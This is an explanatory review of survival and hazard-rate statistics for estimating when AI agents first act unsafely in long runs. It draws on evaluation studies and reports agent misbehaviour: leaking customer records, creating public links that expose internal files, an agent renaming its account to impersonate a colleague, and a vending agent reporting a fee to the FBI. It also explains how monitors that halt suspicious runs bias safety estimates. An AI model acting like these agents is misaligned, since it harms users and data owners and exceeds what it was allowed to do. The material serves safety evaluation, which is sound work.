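# When in a run does an AI agent first act unsafely? Hazard-rate and survival models of agent trajectories

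## From the risk of a step to the risk of a run

Hazard-rate and survival models of AI agents are statistical models of when an agent first does something unsafe during a task. An agent here is a language model working in a loop. The model picks an action (such as a web search, a file edit or a payment), software carries it out, and the model reads the result and picks the next one. A task can take anywhere from five actions to thousands. Safety datasets mostly give each finished task a single label, safe or unsafe. Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026) criticise this in *StepSafe* because it hides the point at which the risk appeared. That timing matters when someone has tested an agent for twenty actions and plans to let it run for a thousand.

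The statistics came from medicine and engineering, where people wanted to know how long patients lived after an operation or how long a vacuum tube lasted. In *Survival Analysis Part I*, a tutorial for cancer researchers, Clark, Bradburn and colleagues (2003) explain that such data need special methods because some patients have not yet had the event when a study closes, so their true survival times are unknown. Agent tests have the same problem, since a test that stops at step 20 cannot show what the agent would have done at step 21.

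### One agent, a thousand runs

An office agent that answers customers' emails might send a file of customer records to someone outside the company. In this example, that is the unsafe event. A *run* is one complete sequence of the agent's steps, from the start of a task to the end or the cut-off; many papers call this a "trajectory". A *step* here is one tool call, and the *first unsafe action* is the earliest step at which the agent sends such a file. A second leak or an apology later in the run does not change the count. *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026), an analysis of agents that lose sight of safety constraints, also treats a run as unsafe from the moment it breaks a constraint, even if someone later repairs the damage.

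Now suppose the company watches 1,000 runs of four steps each. Step 1 is a mailbox search and leaks nothing. Each later step sends a message. At step 2 the agent leaks in 100 runs, which leaves 900 clean. At step 3 it leaks for the first time in 45 of those 900, and at step 4 in 171 of the remaining 855. That leaves 684 clean runs.

The *hazard* at step t, written h_t, is the probability that the event happens at step t, given that it has not happened before. At step 4 it is 171/855, or 20%. The denominator is the 855 runs that were still clean, because only those could have a first leak. The *survival probability* is the chance that a run is still clean after a given number of steps, which is 90% after step 2 and 68.4% after step 4. The *run risk* is the probability that the event happens at least once in a run of that length, or one minus the survival probability. For four steps it is 31.6%.

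An agent's run is divided into steps, so the hazard at each step is a probability. This makes the arithmetic easier than in medical texts, which often define the hazard as an instantaneous rate because a patient can die at any moment.

### The exact rule and the familiar one

To be clean after four steps, a run must get through step 1, then through step 2 having got through step 1, and so on. Each of those conditional probabilities is one minus a hazard, and the definition of conditional probability allows us to multiply them:

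survival after n steps = (1 − h_1)(1 − h_2) … (1 − h_n)

run risk = 1 − ∏(1 − h_t), with t running from 1 to n

For the office agent, the product is 1 × 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.80 = 0.684, which matches the survival already counted. Adding the hazards gives a risk of 35% instead of the correct 31.6%, because the sum applies the risk of step 4 to runs that had already leaked.

The derivation does not require the steps to be independent. The agent may carry a misunderstanding from step 2 to step 4, or grow more careful after a near miss. h_4 already reflects such effects because it describes only the runs that reached step 4 without an unsafe action, with whatever histories those runs have. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, state the rule for success and failure at a task and note that it is exact whatever the dependence between steps. Their version also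 requires that no later step can repair an earlier failure, but agents often retry a failed tool call and succeed. The condition always holds for a first unsafe action, since no later step can change the fact that the first leak happened.

The rule gives the wrong run risk if the step risks include repeat leaks. Suppose an agent that has leaked once leaks again at every later step. A tally over all 1,000 runs would then show a leak in 10% of them at step 2, 14.5% at step 3 and 31.6% at step 4. These figures correctly measure how often each step is unsafe, but they count repeat leaks as well as first ones. Multiplying their complements therefore gives a run risk of 47.4%, when the true risk is 31.6%. Lin, Lan and colleagues bound the size of such errors from the correlation between steps.

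Most people know a shorter formula. If the hazard has the same value p at every step, the product collapses and

run risk = 1 − (1 − p)^n

With p = 0.001, or one first leak per thousand clean steps, a 20-step run has a 2.0% risk of a leak (1 − 0.999^20), and a 1,000-step run has a 63.2% risk (1 − 0.999^1,000). Multiplying p by the number of steps gives nearly the right risk for short runs, but it gives 100% for 1,000 steps. Half of all runs have leaked by about step 693.

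The constant-hazard formula also converts the risk for one run length into the risk for another. If the risk over m steps is r, the risk over n steps is 1 − (1 − r)^(n/m). Many people do this calculation in their heads when they extrapolate a 2% failure rate from a short test to a long job. The result is correct if the conditional risk is the same at every step, but a 20-step test provides no data on whether that still holds at step 900.

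### Reading hazards off incomplete runs

Real tests rarely yield a thousand runs that all reach the same step. Some crash and others hit a step limit. Statisticians call a run *censored* if observation ended before the event happened. Its first unsafe action, if there was going to be one, would have come after the last step observed. *Nonparametric Estimation from Incomplete Observations* (Kaplan and Meier, 1958) describes what is still the standard way to use incomplete runs together with complete ones. The Kaplan-Meier estimator uses the exact rule above but replaces the hazard at each step t with the number of runs whose first unsafe action came at that step, divided by the number still clean and under observation when the step began.

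Six runs of the office agent, each limited to 20 steps, are enough to build the curve by hand. Run A first leaks at step 2, run C at step 5, run D at step 9 and run E at step 14. Run B crashes just after step 5 and run F reaches the limit, both without a leak, so these two runs are censored.

| Step | Runs clean and observed | First leaks | Estimated hazard | Estimated survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
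| 2 | 6 | 1 | 1/6 | 0.833 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 | 1/5 | 0.667 |
| 9 | 3 | 1 | 1/3 | 0.444 |
| 14 | 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 0.222 |

Each survival figure is the one above it multiplied by one minus the hazard in its own row. Between leaks the estimated hazard is zero, so the curve stays flat. Run B is counted in the row for step 5 because it completed that step without a leak. This follows Kaplan and Meier's convention that when an event and a loss share a time, the event comes first. By step 9 run B is no longer in the denominator, so the estimate uses B's observed steps without requiring a guess about what it would have done next.

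The estimated run risk at 20 steps is 77.8%. Counting both censored runs as safe would have given four in six, or 67%, while excluding them would have given 100%.

The four hazards in the table climb from 17% to 50% because each leak is divided by a smaller number of remaining runs, from six down to two, and the table leaves out all the steps with no leak. Counting every step is a better check. In steps 1 to 10, the six runs made 41 tool calls while still clean, with three first leaks, a rate of 7.3% per step. In steps 11 to 20 they made 14, with one first leak, a rate of 7.1%. On this evidence the hazard is flat. *Survival prediction models* (Suresh, Severn and Ghosh, 2022) describes the general form of this method, a table with one row for each subject in each period at risk and a yes or no for the event. The office agent's table would have 55 rows and four yeses. A classification method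 such as logistic regression can then estimate how the hazard varies with the step number, the model or the kind of task. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) applies the method to real agents with censoring at step 20, although the event there is claiming a reward too early, which harms nobody.

Six runs are too few for a precise estimate. By the variance formula in Kaplan and Meier's paper, the survival estimate of 22% at step 20 has a standard error of about 19 percentage points. Larger tests have the same problem at later steps. If the hazard is 1% per step, about 5% of runs are still clean after 300 steps, so a test of 1,000 runs has about 49 left for estimating the hazard at step 301. Lin, Lan and colleagues recommend reporting results separately by length, with the number of runs behind each figure, so that the many early steps do not hide bad estimates at late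 ones.

The curve stops at its last observation. Kaplan and Meier imagine a sample in which half the items die within a day and the other half are alive after 1,000 days. They write that the right report is 50% survival *at 1,000 days*, with no claim about survival forever. Likewise, an agent test that ends at step 20 supports an estimate only up to step 20.

Short runs are still useful when long ones are available. In another of Kaplan and Meier's examples, 100 items are tested for two years and 1,000 more for only one. Pooling both groups puts one-year survival at 25.5%. Of the 30 items in the small group that survived the first year, 15 also survived the second, a conditional survival rate of 50%. Multiplying the two rates gives a two-year survival of about 12.7%. A laboratory with many short runs and a few long ones can combine them in the same way, using the short runs to help estimate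 the early part of the curve and the long ones to estimate the later hazards, provided both come from the same agent on the same sort of task.

All of this rests on an assumption about why runs end. Clark and colleagues put it in medical terms: patients who drop out must be as likely to have the event later as patients who stay. A fixed step limit is harmless in this respect. A monitor that halts runs when they start to look suspicious is not, since the runs it removes are the ones most likely to leak soon, and the survivors make the agent look safer than it is. Kaplan and Meier, who thought the assumption "deserves careful scrutiny", also showed that the recorded times alone can never reveal a violation. One has to know how the runs ended. (A run that finishes its task is a different case again: completion is a *competing event*, an ending that rules out any later leak.)

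### Two ways the simple formula fails

Some runs may be riskier than others from start to finish. Suppose half the office agent's tasks involve no customer records and have zero hazard, while the other half have a constant hazard of 0.002. The average hazard at step 1 is still 0.001 and the run risk over 20 steps is still 2.0%, so a short test could not distinguish this agent from the earlier one. Over 1,000 steps, however, its run risk is 43.2%, whereas the simple formula gives 63.2%. Risky runs drop out of the count once they leak, so harmless runs make up a growing share of those that remain. The hazard measured across all remaining runs therefore falls, although no single run has become safer. Statisticians call such unobserved differences *frailty* or heterogeneity. Zhao (2026) shows in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that the same problem affects published curves of agents' success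 at tasks, where the event is task failure. Curves that look like a falling hazard can come from tasks that each have a constant one.

The hazard may also change within a single run. An agent can't leak a customer database before opening it, but once the records are in its context, any message it sends could leak them. *SafetyDrift* (2026), a method for predicting violations before they occur, models this increase by tracking the most sensitive data an agent has touched, on a scale from none to credentials, and the most powerful kind of tool it has used, from read-only access up to the network. Neither level can fall during a run, and a run that enters the model's "violated" state stays there. The hazard can also decrease, since an agent might run its riskiest commands during setup and then settle into routine work.

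The risk of a long run depends heavily on the hazard after the short test ends. Suppose the hazard is 0.001 per step for the first 20 steps. A 20-step test then again shows a risk of 2.0%, however the hazard changes later. If the hazard rises to 0.003 after step 20, the risk over 1,000 steps is 94.8%. If it drops to 0.0001, the risk is 11.1%.

### Which step was the first

These estimates can be no better than the labels they rely on, and someone has to decide at which step each run turned unsafe. *DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses such labels to test a guardrail, a program that checks each proposed action before it executes. It defines the first hazard step as the earliest one whose proposed action would cause a concrete hazardous outcome if executed. In one example, an agent locates an internal file, moves it into a workspace folder and later creates a public link to it. Each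 operation looks routine, but the link exposes the data, so creating it is the first hazard step under this definition.

Their labelling follows three rules. First, the boundary must be a concrete hazard, so an action that is only sensitive or looks bad does not qualify. Second, the labeller picks the earliest action that by itself crosses the boundary. Third, if the record of a run does not show clearly where the boundary lay, the run keeps its overall verdict but is excluded from every measure of timing. For benchmarks without reliable step labels, GPT-5.1 proposes a label, two people review it independently, and adjudication settles their disagreements.

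Before adjudication, the two reviewers chose exactly the same first unsafe step in 79.6% to 88.1% of cases across three sets of agent tasks, and steps no more than one apart in 89.6% to 95.1%. An error of one step hardly changes a curve that runs to step 1,000, but it can matter considerably when runs last six steps. If slow, cumulative drifts into danger are harder to date than blunt violations, leaving out the unclear runs will also remove too many of these drifts from the timing data, and the estimated hazard late in a run will be too low.

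Other definitions place the event at a different point in the same run. Gu and colleagues mark three points in every unsafe run: the first action that shows concrete preparation for the violation (the signal), the action that crosses the boundary, and the action that causes the harm. Attempts count as crossings, and an irreversible attempt counts as harm even if the system reports that it failed. In the shared-file case, moving the file might be the signal, and creating the link might be both the crossing and the harm. A survival curve for time to first signal would then fall earlier than one for time to harm, even though the agent's behaviour was the same.

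In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to trace each task failure back to the earliest fault that led to it. In 37 of 88 runs, that fault came before the step that human labellers had marked as decisive.

A step's number and its hazard also depend on what counts as a step. *HINTBench* (2026), a benchmark for locating risky steps, numbers every message, starting with the system instructions at 0 and including the user's request and each tool's reply. Gu and colleagues number only the agent's own actions. With one request at the start and one reply after each action, the agent's third action is number 3 for Gu and colleagues and number 6 in HINTBench. A hazard of 0.001 per action becomes roughly 0.0005 per message. Either figure gives the right run risk if the length of the run is in the same unit. Using the per-message hazard with a length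 of 1,000 actions lowers the estimate from 63.2% to 39.4%.

Sometimes no way of counting steps measures exposure to danger well. Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated software company that was supposed to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find a repository. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for an answer. The log holds 201 events over 22 minutes, 98 of them agent actions. Of these actions, only the renaming and the misdirected message changed anything outside the agent. The agent had little opportunity to do harm during most of the waiting, so counting it as exposure makes the hazard per step look small. *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* therefore counts safety-critical opportunities, the moments when a violation is possible, and defines the hazard per opportunity. This is closer to what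 we want to know about the agent, but calculating the risk per run also requires knowing how many such opportunities a run in deployment will contain.

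## Multiplying step risks when steps are correlated: a household-task agent

Calculating run risk exactly requires the hazard at each step, and measuring hazards means following whole runs up to their first unsafe action. It is often easier to get an *average step risk*, which is the share of all runs in which a given step goes wrong, whatever happened earlier. A team that audits logged actions without checking what came before them gets these averages. Lin and colleagues prove how far off the run risk can be when such averages are used in place of hazards, then measure the error for language-model agents doing chores in a simulated house. The event in their experiments is a failed step in a harmless task, not an unsafe action.

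### Three percentages for the same step

For the office agent that keeps leaking after its first leak, three different sets of percentages describe the same 1,000 runs.

| Figure | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Run risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard: first leaks among runs still clean | 10% | 5% | 20% | Multiply the complements: 31.6% |
| First leaks among all runs | 10% | 4.5% | 17.1% | Add: 31.6% |
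| Average step risk: all leaks among all runs | 10% | 14.5% | 31.6% | No exact rule |

Adding up the first leaks at each step gives the share of runs that leak, because each run can have only one first leak. The average step risks aren't enough to calculate that share, because they don't show whether the runs that leaked at step 4 were the same ones that leaked at step 3.

Li (2026), in *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents*, proves that a cap on every average step risk guarantees only that the run risk is at most the sum of the caps. A cap on every hazard guarantees a lower limit, found by multiplying the steps' minimum chances of staying safe and subtracting the product from 1. With 20 steps and a cap of 2% on each, the run risk is at most 40% if the caps are on average step risks and 33.2% if they are on hazards.

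### One coin, two steps

Lin and colleagues illustrate the problem with an agent that takes two steps, both decided by the same fair coin flip. Both steps succeed on heads and fail on tails. Each step succeeds half the time, so multiplying the two rates gives the whole run a 25% chance of success, but the true chance is 50%.

Now suppose step 1 succeeds on heads and step 2 on tails. Each step still succeeds half the time, but every run fails at exactly one step. A tester who saw only the step averages could not tell the two agents apart. If the agents reported 50% confidence at each step, those reports would be perfectly calibrated, meaning they match how often the steps succeed, but their product, 25%, would be the wrong success rate for a whole run of either agent.

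With two steps, one extra number is enough to correct the product:

P(both succeed) = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the average success rates and ρ is the correlation between the two outcomes. For the first coin agent, ρ is 1, which gives 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. For the other, ρ is −1, which gives 0. Moderate correlations have smaller effects. In Li's example, two steps each fail 5% of the time, with a correlation of 0.298. The run risk is then 8.3%, compared with 9.75% under independence, while the chance that both steps fail rises from 0.25% to 1.7%. Li measured this mean correlation between two stages of a system for classifying network attacks, where a stage fails if its shortlist of labels omits the correct one.

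### A hundred steps of 1%

For longer runs, the run risk is at least the largest step risk and at most the sum of the step risks, however the steps depend on each other. The lower limit holds because every run that fails at the riskiest step is a failed run. The upper limit holds because every failed run fails at one or more steps, so the sum counts it at least once. *ToolChain-CRC* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) derives the same two limits for the product formula, but the argument here does not need that formula.

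The limits on run risk can be very far apart. In 10,000 runs of 100 steps, an average risk of 1% at each step means that 100 runs fail at each step, for 10,000 failures in all. The run risk is 1% if the same 100 runs fail at every step, 100% if every run fails exactly once, and 63.4% if the steps are independent.

All three cases average one failure per run. Dependence changes only how those failures are spread across runs. When runs that have already failed are the most likely to fail again, the failures are concentrated in fewer runs and more runs have none. Multiplying the averages therefore overstates run risk when the coupling is positive. The office agent is an extreme case because its leaks always continue, so its run risk of 31.6% equals its largest average step risk.

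If one failure is enough to fail the run and the average risk at each step is fixed, positive correlation between step failures makes reliability fall more slowly as tasks get longer. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) instead cites this correlation as a reason to expect reliability to fall faster than linearly, observing that a confused agent tends to stay confused. Such an agent does make more errors than one that recovers, but the extra errors occur in runs that have already failed. They raise the average risk of later steps without changing the hazard of a first failure. Persistent confusion can still make an agent less reliable on tasks where it could have repaired an early mistake, such as those in *Beyond pass@1*, which are graded on the final state of the agent's files.

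Li shows that measuring the correlation between every pair of steps isn't enough to determine the run risk, even with only three steps. Suppose each of three steps fails half the time and every pair has a correlation of 0.08. One agent with these figures has no failures in 27% of runs, two in 69% and three in 4%. Another has no failures in 4%, one in 69% and three in 27%. The first agent's run risk is 73% and the second's is 96%, while independent steps would give 87.5%. So the run risk can exceed the independent figure even when every pair of steps has a positive correlation.

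Pairs of steps still give a better upper limit. Li proves that the run risk is at most the sum of the step risks minus the overlaps between neighbouring steps, where an overlap is the share of runs in which both steps fail. (Other sets of pairs also work if they link all the steps without forming a loop.) In the 100-step example, if each of the 99 overlaps is 0.5%, the run risk is at most 100% − 49.5% = 50.5%, which is below the figure for independent steps.

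### The coupling coefficient

Lin and colleagues avoid the trouble with pairs by comparing each step with everything that came before it. Their Proposition 2 uses four quantities:

- p_k is the average success rate of step k over all runs.
- R_{k−1} is the reliability of the run so far, or the probability that steps 1 to k − 1 all succeeded.
- q_k is the success rate of step k among runs with no earlier failure. It equals one minus the hazard.
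- ρ_k is the *coupling coefficient*, the correlation between success at step k and having had no failure before it.

The proposition states that the product of the average success rates differs from R, the true reliability of a run of n steps, by at most the sum of the differences between the conditional and average success rates over all steps after the first. The coupling coefficient determines each of those differences.

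|R − p₁p₂…p_n| ≤ |q₂ − p₂| + … + |q_n − p_n|

q_k − p_k = ρ_k √(p_k(1 − p_k)) √((1 − R_{k−1})/R_{k−1})

The proof of the inequality starts from the product of averages and replaces each average with its conditional rate, one step at a time. Each replacement changes the product by q_k − p_k times the other factors, none of which exceeds 1. After the last replacement, the product is the exact rule for R. The equation for q_k − p_k comes from writing the difference as a covariance divided by R_{k−1}, then writing the covariance in terms of the correlation. If no coupling coefficient is negative, no replacement lowers the product, so using the product of averages never understates the run risk.

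At step 3, the office agent avoids a leak in 95% of the runs that are still clean but in only 85.5% of all runs, which gives a coupling coefficient of 0.81. At step 4, the rates are 80% and 68.4%, and the coefficient is 0.61. The error bound is the sum of the gaps between these rates, 9.5 + 11.6 = 21.1 percentage points. Multiplying the averages gives a run risk of 47.4% instead of 31.6%, so the actual error is 15.8 points.

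The factor √((1 − R)/R), where R is the reliability so far (the fraction of runs still clean), is about 0.33 when R is 90%, 1 at 50%, 3 at 10%, and about 10 at 1%. When nearly all runs are clean, they make up almost the whole population and so cannot differ much from the average, but when few are left, they may be quite unlike the rest. The same weak correlation therefore allows a much larger gap between clean runs and the average late in a run than early on.

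These gaps also add up, so the bound soon becomes useless. Lin and colleagues consider 20 steps that each succeed 90% of the time. Once the coupling coefficients reach about 0.13, the bound exceeds 1 and gives no information, because two probabilities can never differ by more than 1. The bound takes more steps to reach 1 when failures are rarer. If the step risk is 0.1%, a coupling of 0.13 over 20 steps gives a bound of less than one percentage point, though the run risk itself is only about 2%. Over 1,000 steps at the same step risk, a coupling of about 0.04 pushes the bound past 1. The exact formula, with its signs and all its factors, still holds at that length, but it requires the hazards, and anyone who has those can calculate the run risk directly.

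### Questions in a chain

Lin and colleagues first tested the strength of this coupling where they expected little of it. They gave the model Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct chains of four unrelated questions, either school mathematics problems from GSM8K or trivia from TriviaQA. The model answered the questions in each chain either in one shared context or in separate contexts, which made four conditions with 150 chains each. A step was one question, and the event was a wrong answer. No answer depended on an earlier one, so only the shared context could connect the errors.

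Errors were detectably correlated in only one condition, mathematics in a shared context. The average correlation between pairs of steps there was 0.089, with a 95% interval from 0.023 to 0.159. In the other three conditions it was between 0 and 0.02. In the shared-context mathematics condition, 58.0% of chains contained an error, while multiplying the average success rates implied an error rate of 62.8%. With separate contexts, the figures were 62.0% and 60.8%. Lin and colleagues treat the one positive result as only a hypothesis, because the interval barely excludes zero and they did not correct for running four tests.

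In the same chains, the model's overconfidence caused a much larger error than ignoring the correlation did. Across the four conditions, it stated confidences of 90% to 98%, but only 73% to 79% of its answers were right. Multiplying its stated confidences gives a failure risk of 16.0% for the shared mathematics chains, 42 points below the true risk. Ignoring the correlation raised the estimate by about 5 points. Anyone who multiplies an agent's stated confidences should therefore compare them with actual outcomes before correcting for correlation.

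### Chores in a simulated house

ALFWorld is a text-based household simulator. The agent reads a description of its surroundings, gives a command and reads the result, so each action affects what it sees next. Lin and colleagues ran two models on 134 games with a limit of 50 steps of one action each. They analysed 512 runs of Qwen3.5-9B, which completed 51% of them, and 416 runs of Llama-3.1-8B, which completed 32%. Both models played the same games several times, so comparing repeats of one game shows how far failures cluster within runs when task difficulty stays the same.

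The simulator's planner can work out how many moves remain to the goal. By default, a step fails if it increases that number. Of the two other labels tested, one requires an admissible action and the other requires progress towards the goal. The table gives the coupling coefficients within games, with 95% intervals.

| A step succeeds if the action | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| does not move away from the goal | 0.035 (0.002 to 0.067) | 0.021 (−0.006 to 0.047) |
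| is admissible | 0.178 (0.123 to 0.236) | 0.267 (0.202 to 0.329) |
| makes progress towards the goal | 0.395 (0.304 to 0.478) | 0.265 (0.119 to 0.404) |

All six estimates are positive, and only Llama's interval under the default label includes zero. About 96% of steps count as successes under that label, which leaves little variation to measure. The Llama figures also exclude 96 runs, because the researchers discarded a whole batch of 32 whenever a single planner call took more than two minutes.

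For Qwen under the default label, multiplying the averages gives a 51.0% risk of at least one failed step in the first 20, while the observed risk was 37.8%. The error of 13.2 points is within the proposition's bound of 23.3. At 50 steps, the product gives 86.1% and the observed risk is 72.6%. The error is similar, but the bound has grown to 75.7 points.

These run risks have two limitations. First, they pool all the games, and the pooled coupling coefficient is 0.079, more than twice the value within games. Some games are harder than others, so failures would cluster in the hard ones even if no error ever led to another. The pooled figure is the right one for predicting run risk on the same mix of games, but it could be wrong for a different mix. Second, the 72.6% figure for step 50 must describe only the runs still going at that limit, because only 201 of the 512 Qwen runs (39%) contained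 a failed step at all. Successful runs tended to finish early, so the runs that reached the limit were mostly unsuccessful. Wang and colleagues note more generally that repeated failures can stretch a task from twenty operations to eighty, so the length of a run is partly a result of its errors.

A larger comparison found a bigger gap in the same direction. In *APIFlow-Bench*, Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models chains of up to 20 subtasks in simulated software services, such as renewing an expired login or correcting a rejected request. They also tested each subtask alone and multiplied the success rates to predict how often whole chains would succeed. For chains of two subtasks, the predicted and observed failure rates were both about 16%. For chains of 20, the predicted failure rate was 58.6%, but the observed rate was 25.6%. These figures exclude two groups of tasks that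 contained many chains no model could pass.

Part of that gap comes from the grading, because an agent can miss some intermediate checks and still pass a chain if it gets the last subtask right, along with any earlier ones the result depends on. Wan and colleagues attribute the rest to correlated competence, meaning that a model that handles the early part of a simulated service usually handles the later parts too. They do not separate the two contributions, so the 33-point difference does not measure coupling alone. As in ALFWorld, the event was a task failure that harmed nobody.

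### When a failed step is final

Proposition 2 treats any failed step as irrecoverable. This suits an irreversible unsafe action such as an unauthorised disclosure, which Wang and colleagues count as a safety failure regardless of the agent's final answer.

Household mistakes can often be undone. In 60% of the Qwen runs with an error, the agent later got back to being as close to the goal as it was before its first error. But only 10% of the runs with an error completed the task, because undoing the damage used up too many of the 50 steps. The published percentages imply that roughly 70 of the 311 error-free runs also missed the goal, which is possible because the default label doesn't count moves that achieve nothing as errors. The product of step reliabilities therefore describes how often the agent gets through a run without an error, which differs from how often it completes the task.

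Labels alone can produce coupling between steps. In Li's original test of the network classifier, the second stage's label was the first stage's label under another name in all 20,958 samples, so missing one nearly always meant missing the other. When Li gave the second stage its own task, the mean correlation was 0.30. A safety team could make the same mistake by counting "opened a public link" and "exposed a file" as two steps when a single action does both.

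Lin and colleagues discuss another convention, under which a step succeeds if the run can still reach its goal afterwards. A repairable mistake then doesn't count as a failure, and a run succeeds exactly when all its steps do. But nobody can observe this label while the agent is working, because deciding whether success is still possible is the same problem as forecasting the run.

Opoku and Banahene combine the step scores with the product formula but use the result only as a score for ranking runs by risk. They then use complete past runs with known outcomes to set the threshold for accepting a run, so the steps within a run may depend on one another in any way. But the basic guarantee requires past and future runs to be exchangeable, which roughly means that they come from the same mix of tasks and conditions. A set of 20-step tests does not meet that requirement for an agent that will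 run for 1,000 steps.

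## When one error makes the next more likely

An agent's mistakes also accumulate over a long run. A language model chooses each action from its *context*, the text it receives at that moment, which for an agent includes its earlier actions and their results. By step 900, the context may hold many more mistakes than a 20-step test has time to produce. If these mistakes make further ones more likely, the hazard late in the run will be higher than the test suggests.

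This effect can raise the risk of a second error, or of a different, more serious event, such as an unsafe action after an ordinary mistake. It can't raise the hazard of an agent's first error, because the context contains none of the agent's own errors until then. The evidence comes mainly from errors in harmless tasks.

### Planting wrong answers in the history

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave language models a task with almost no difficulty except its length. The model receives a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. On each turn, the model is given one word and must add that word's number to a running total and report the result. A step is one turn, and the event is a wrong update. An update is correct if the new total equals the model's last reported total plus the right number, even if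 that last total was wrong, so an old mistake carried forward doesn't count as a new one.

All but the two smallest models got the first turn right nearly every time. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error, and accuracy on individual turns fell as the runs went on. Either the growing context or the errors in it could explain the decline. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones in the same format, set the share that were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. The histories were equally long, so any difference in accuracy came from the errors.

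The smaller models were less accurate at turn 100 than at turn 1, even when every earlier answer was correct. Their accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers in the history rose. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were almost perfect at turn 100 after a correct history, but they also got worse as the share of errors rose. Sinha and colleagues call this effect of earlier errors *self-conditioning*. They suspect that it comes from training models to predict how a text is likely to continue, since a text full of errors probably continues with more of them.

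They chart the loss of accuracy but don't give percentages. *Pigeonholing* (2026) tested a similar effect and reported that performance dropped by 10–42% after one earlier mistake and 24–62% after five. Its experimenters picked the planted mistakes at random from multiple-choice options, so the models might never have made those mistakes themselves.

Showing the model only its most recent turns reduced self-conditioning. This works for keeping a running total because the model needs only the latest figure, but removing an agent's early steps from its context may also remove its instructions.

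### Reasoning models

Qwen3 models with "thinking" switched on, which write out their reasoning before they answer, did not self-condition. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning rewards these models for getting the task right, which may make them less likely to continue a pattern. The software also deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model works out each turn afresh. The models' written reasoning did not refer back to old answers. Asking ordinary Gemma 3 models to reason step by step did not have the same benefit.

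Other experiments limit how far this result extends. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, showed 11 reasoning models one or two failed attempts at a problem, told them to check each attempt, and asked for a new solution. In the Game of 24, where the player combines four numbers to make 24, Qwen3-32B solved 78.5% of the puzzles with no earlier attempt in view, 43.4% with one failed attempt and 25.5% with two. Warning the models that the attempt was wrong did not restore their accuracy. GPT-5, which took only the competition mathematics tests, was much steadier. With one failed attempt in view, its score changed by between a 1-point gain and a 6-point loss.

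The two results are compatible because a model can copy the reasoning in a failed attempt at the same puzzle, while an old total is little help in looking up the next word. An agent debugging a program is closer to the puzzle solver, since its failed attempts concern a problem it still has to solve. Stronger models are less affected by their earlier errors, but having a model reason before it acts does not guarantee that those errors stop mattering.

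### Errors that cluster without causing each other

In these experiments, the researchers chose which histories contained errors. Records of ordinary runs lack that control, and hard tasks produce errors both early and late. Suppose half of all tasks carry an error risk of 1% at every step and the other half 20%, with all steps in a task independent. The second step then goes wrong about twice as often after a wrong first step (19.1%) as after a correct one (9.5%), even though no error caused another.

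Many published figures mix the effect of an earlier error with the difficulty of the task. Wang and colleagues cite a coding agent whose edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time overall but only 57.2% after a failed edit. Some of that drop must come from edits that were difficult from the start. They also cite failure-prediction data in which most of the apparent skill came from telling hard tasks from easy ones, while early predictions within a single task were close to chance. Lin and colleagues found that more than half of the coupling between steps in the ALFWorld household tasks disappeared when they compared repeats of the same game.

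*Capable but Unreliable* (Lee, 2026) is the most careful analysis of recorded runs. It uses Toolathlon, a benchmark in which 22 models each attempted 108 tasks three times with software such as Gmail, Notion and Kubernetes. A step is one tool call. Lee counts a call as off-path if its tool appears in half or fewer of the successful runs of that task by other model families. An off-path call is not necessarily a mistake, let alone unsafe, because an agent can succeed with an unusual tool.

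Lee analyzed 35,045 pairs of consecutive calls from cases where the same model had both succeeded and failed at the same task. After an off-path call, the next call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to be off-path (95% interval 20.2 to 25.2), compared with a baseline of 18.1%. The increase was 24.7 points in failed runs and 20.7 in successful ones. The calculation compares calls within a run, so a task that is difficult throughout cannot explain the result.

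Wang and colleagues count this finding, along with the planted-error experiment, as support for a causal claim. The support from Toolathlon is weaker, because nobody assigned the off-path calls at random. A difficult stretch in the middle of a run could produce several in a row, and so could simple retrying. Agents in Toolathlon tried the same tool again after about 47% of errors, and *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) studies small models that repeat a call that just failed. Lee accepts that the data are observational and proposes an experiment that copies a run at the point where it drifts and steers only one copy back towards the usual tools.

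Sinha and colleagues also looked for self-conditioning in annotated failures from realistic tasks. They judged that about 48% of failures in ALFWorld, 33% in the shopping benchmark WebShop and 20% in GAIA, a set of research questions, resembled it. These figures measure how common the pattern is among failures, but we can't tell from them how many of the failed runs would have succeeded without the earlier error.

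### A vending machine and a full memory

If context length alone caused late failures, breakdowns should begin around the time the context fills up. Backlund and Petersson (2025) tested this in *Vending-Bench*, where agents ran a simulated vending machine. The agents ordered stock by email, set prices and paid a $2 daily fee, and they could see the last 30,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) of their history. Each model had five runs of up to 2,000 messages. Backlund and Petersson treated business failure as the event and dated it by the day sales stopped.

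On average, Claude 3.5 Sonnet stopped making sales 51 days after its memory filled, while Claude 3.5 Haiku stopped 24 days before its memory filled. Across nine models, the correlation between the date memory filled and the date sales stopped was only 0.167. Agents with a larger memory also did worse than agents with a smaller one. The trigger appears from the logs to be more specific. An agent would assume that an order had arrived on the morning of its delivery date, fail to restock the machine, and then pursue an imagined crisis. In one run, Sonnet declared the business closed and reported the continuing $2 fee to the FBI as a cybercrime.

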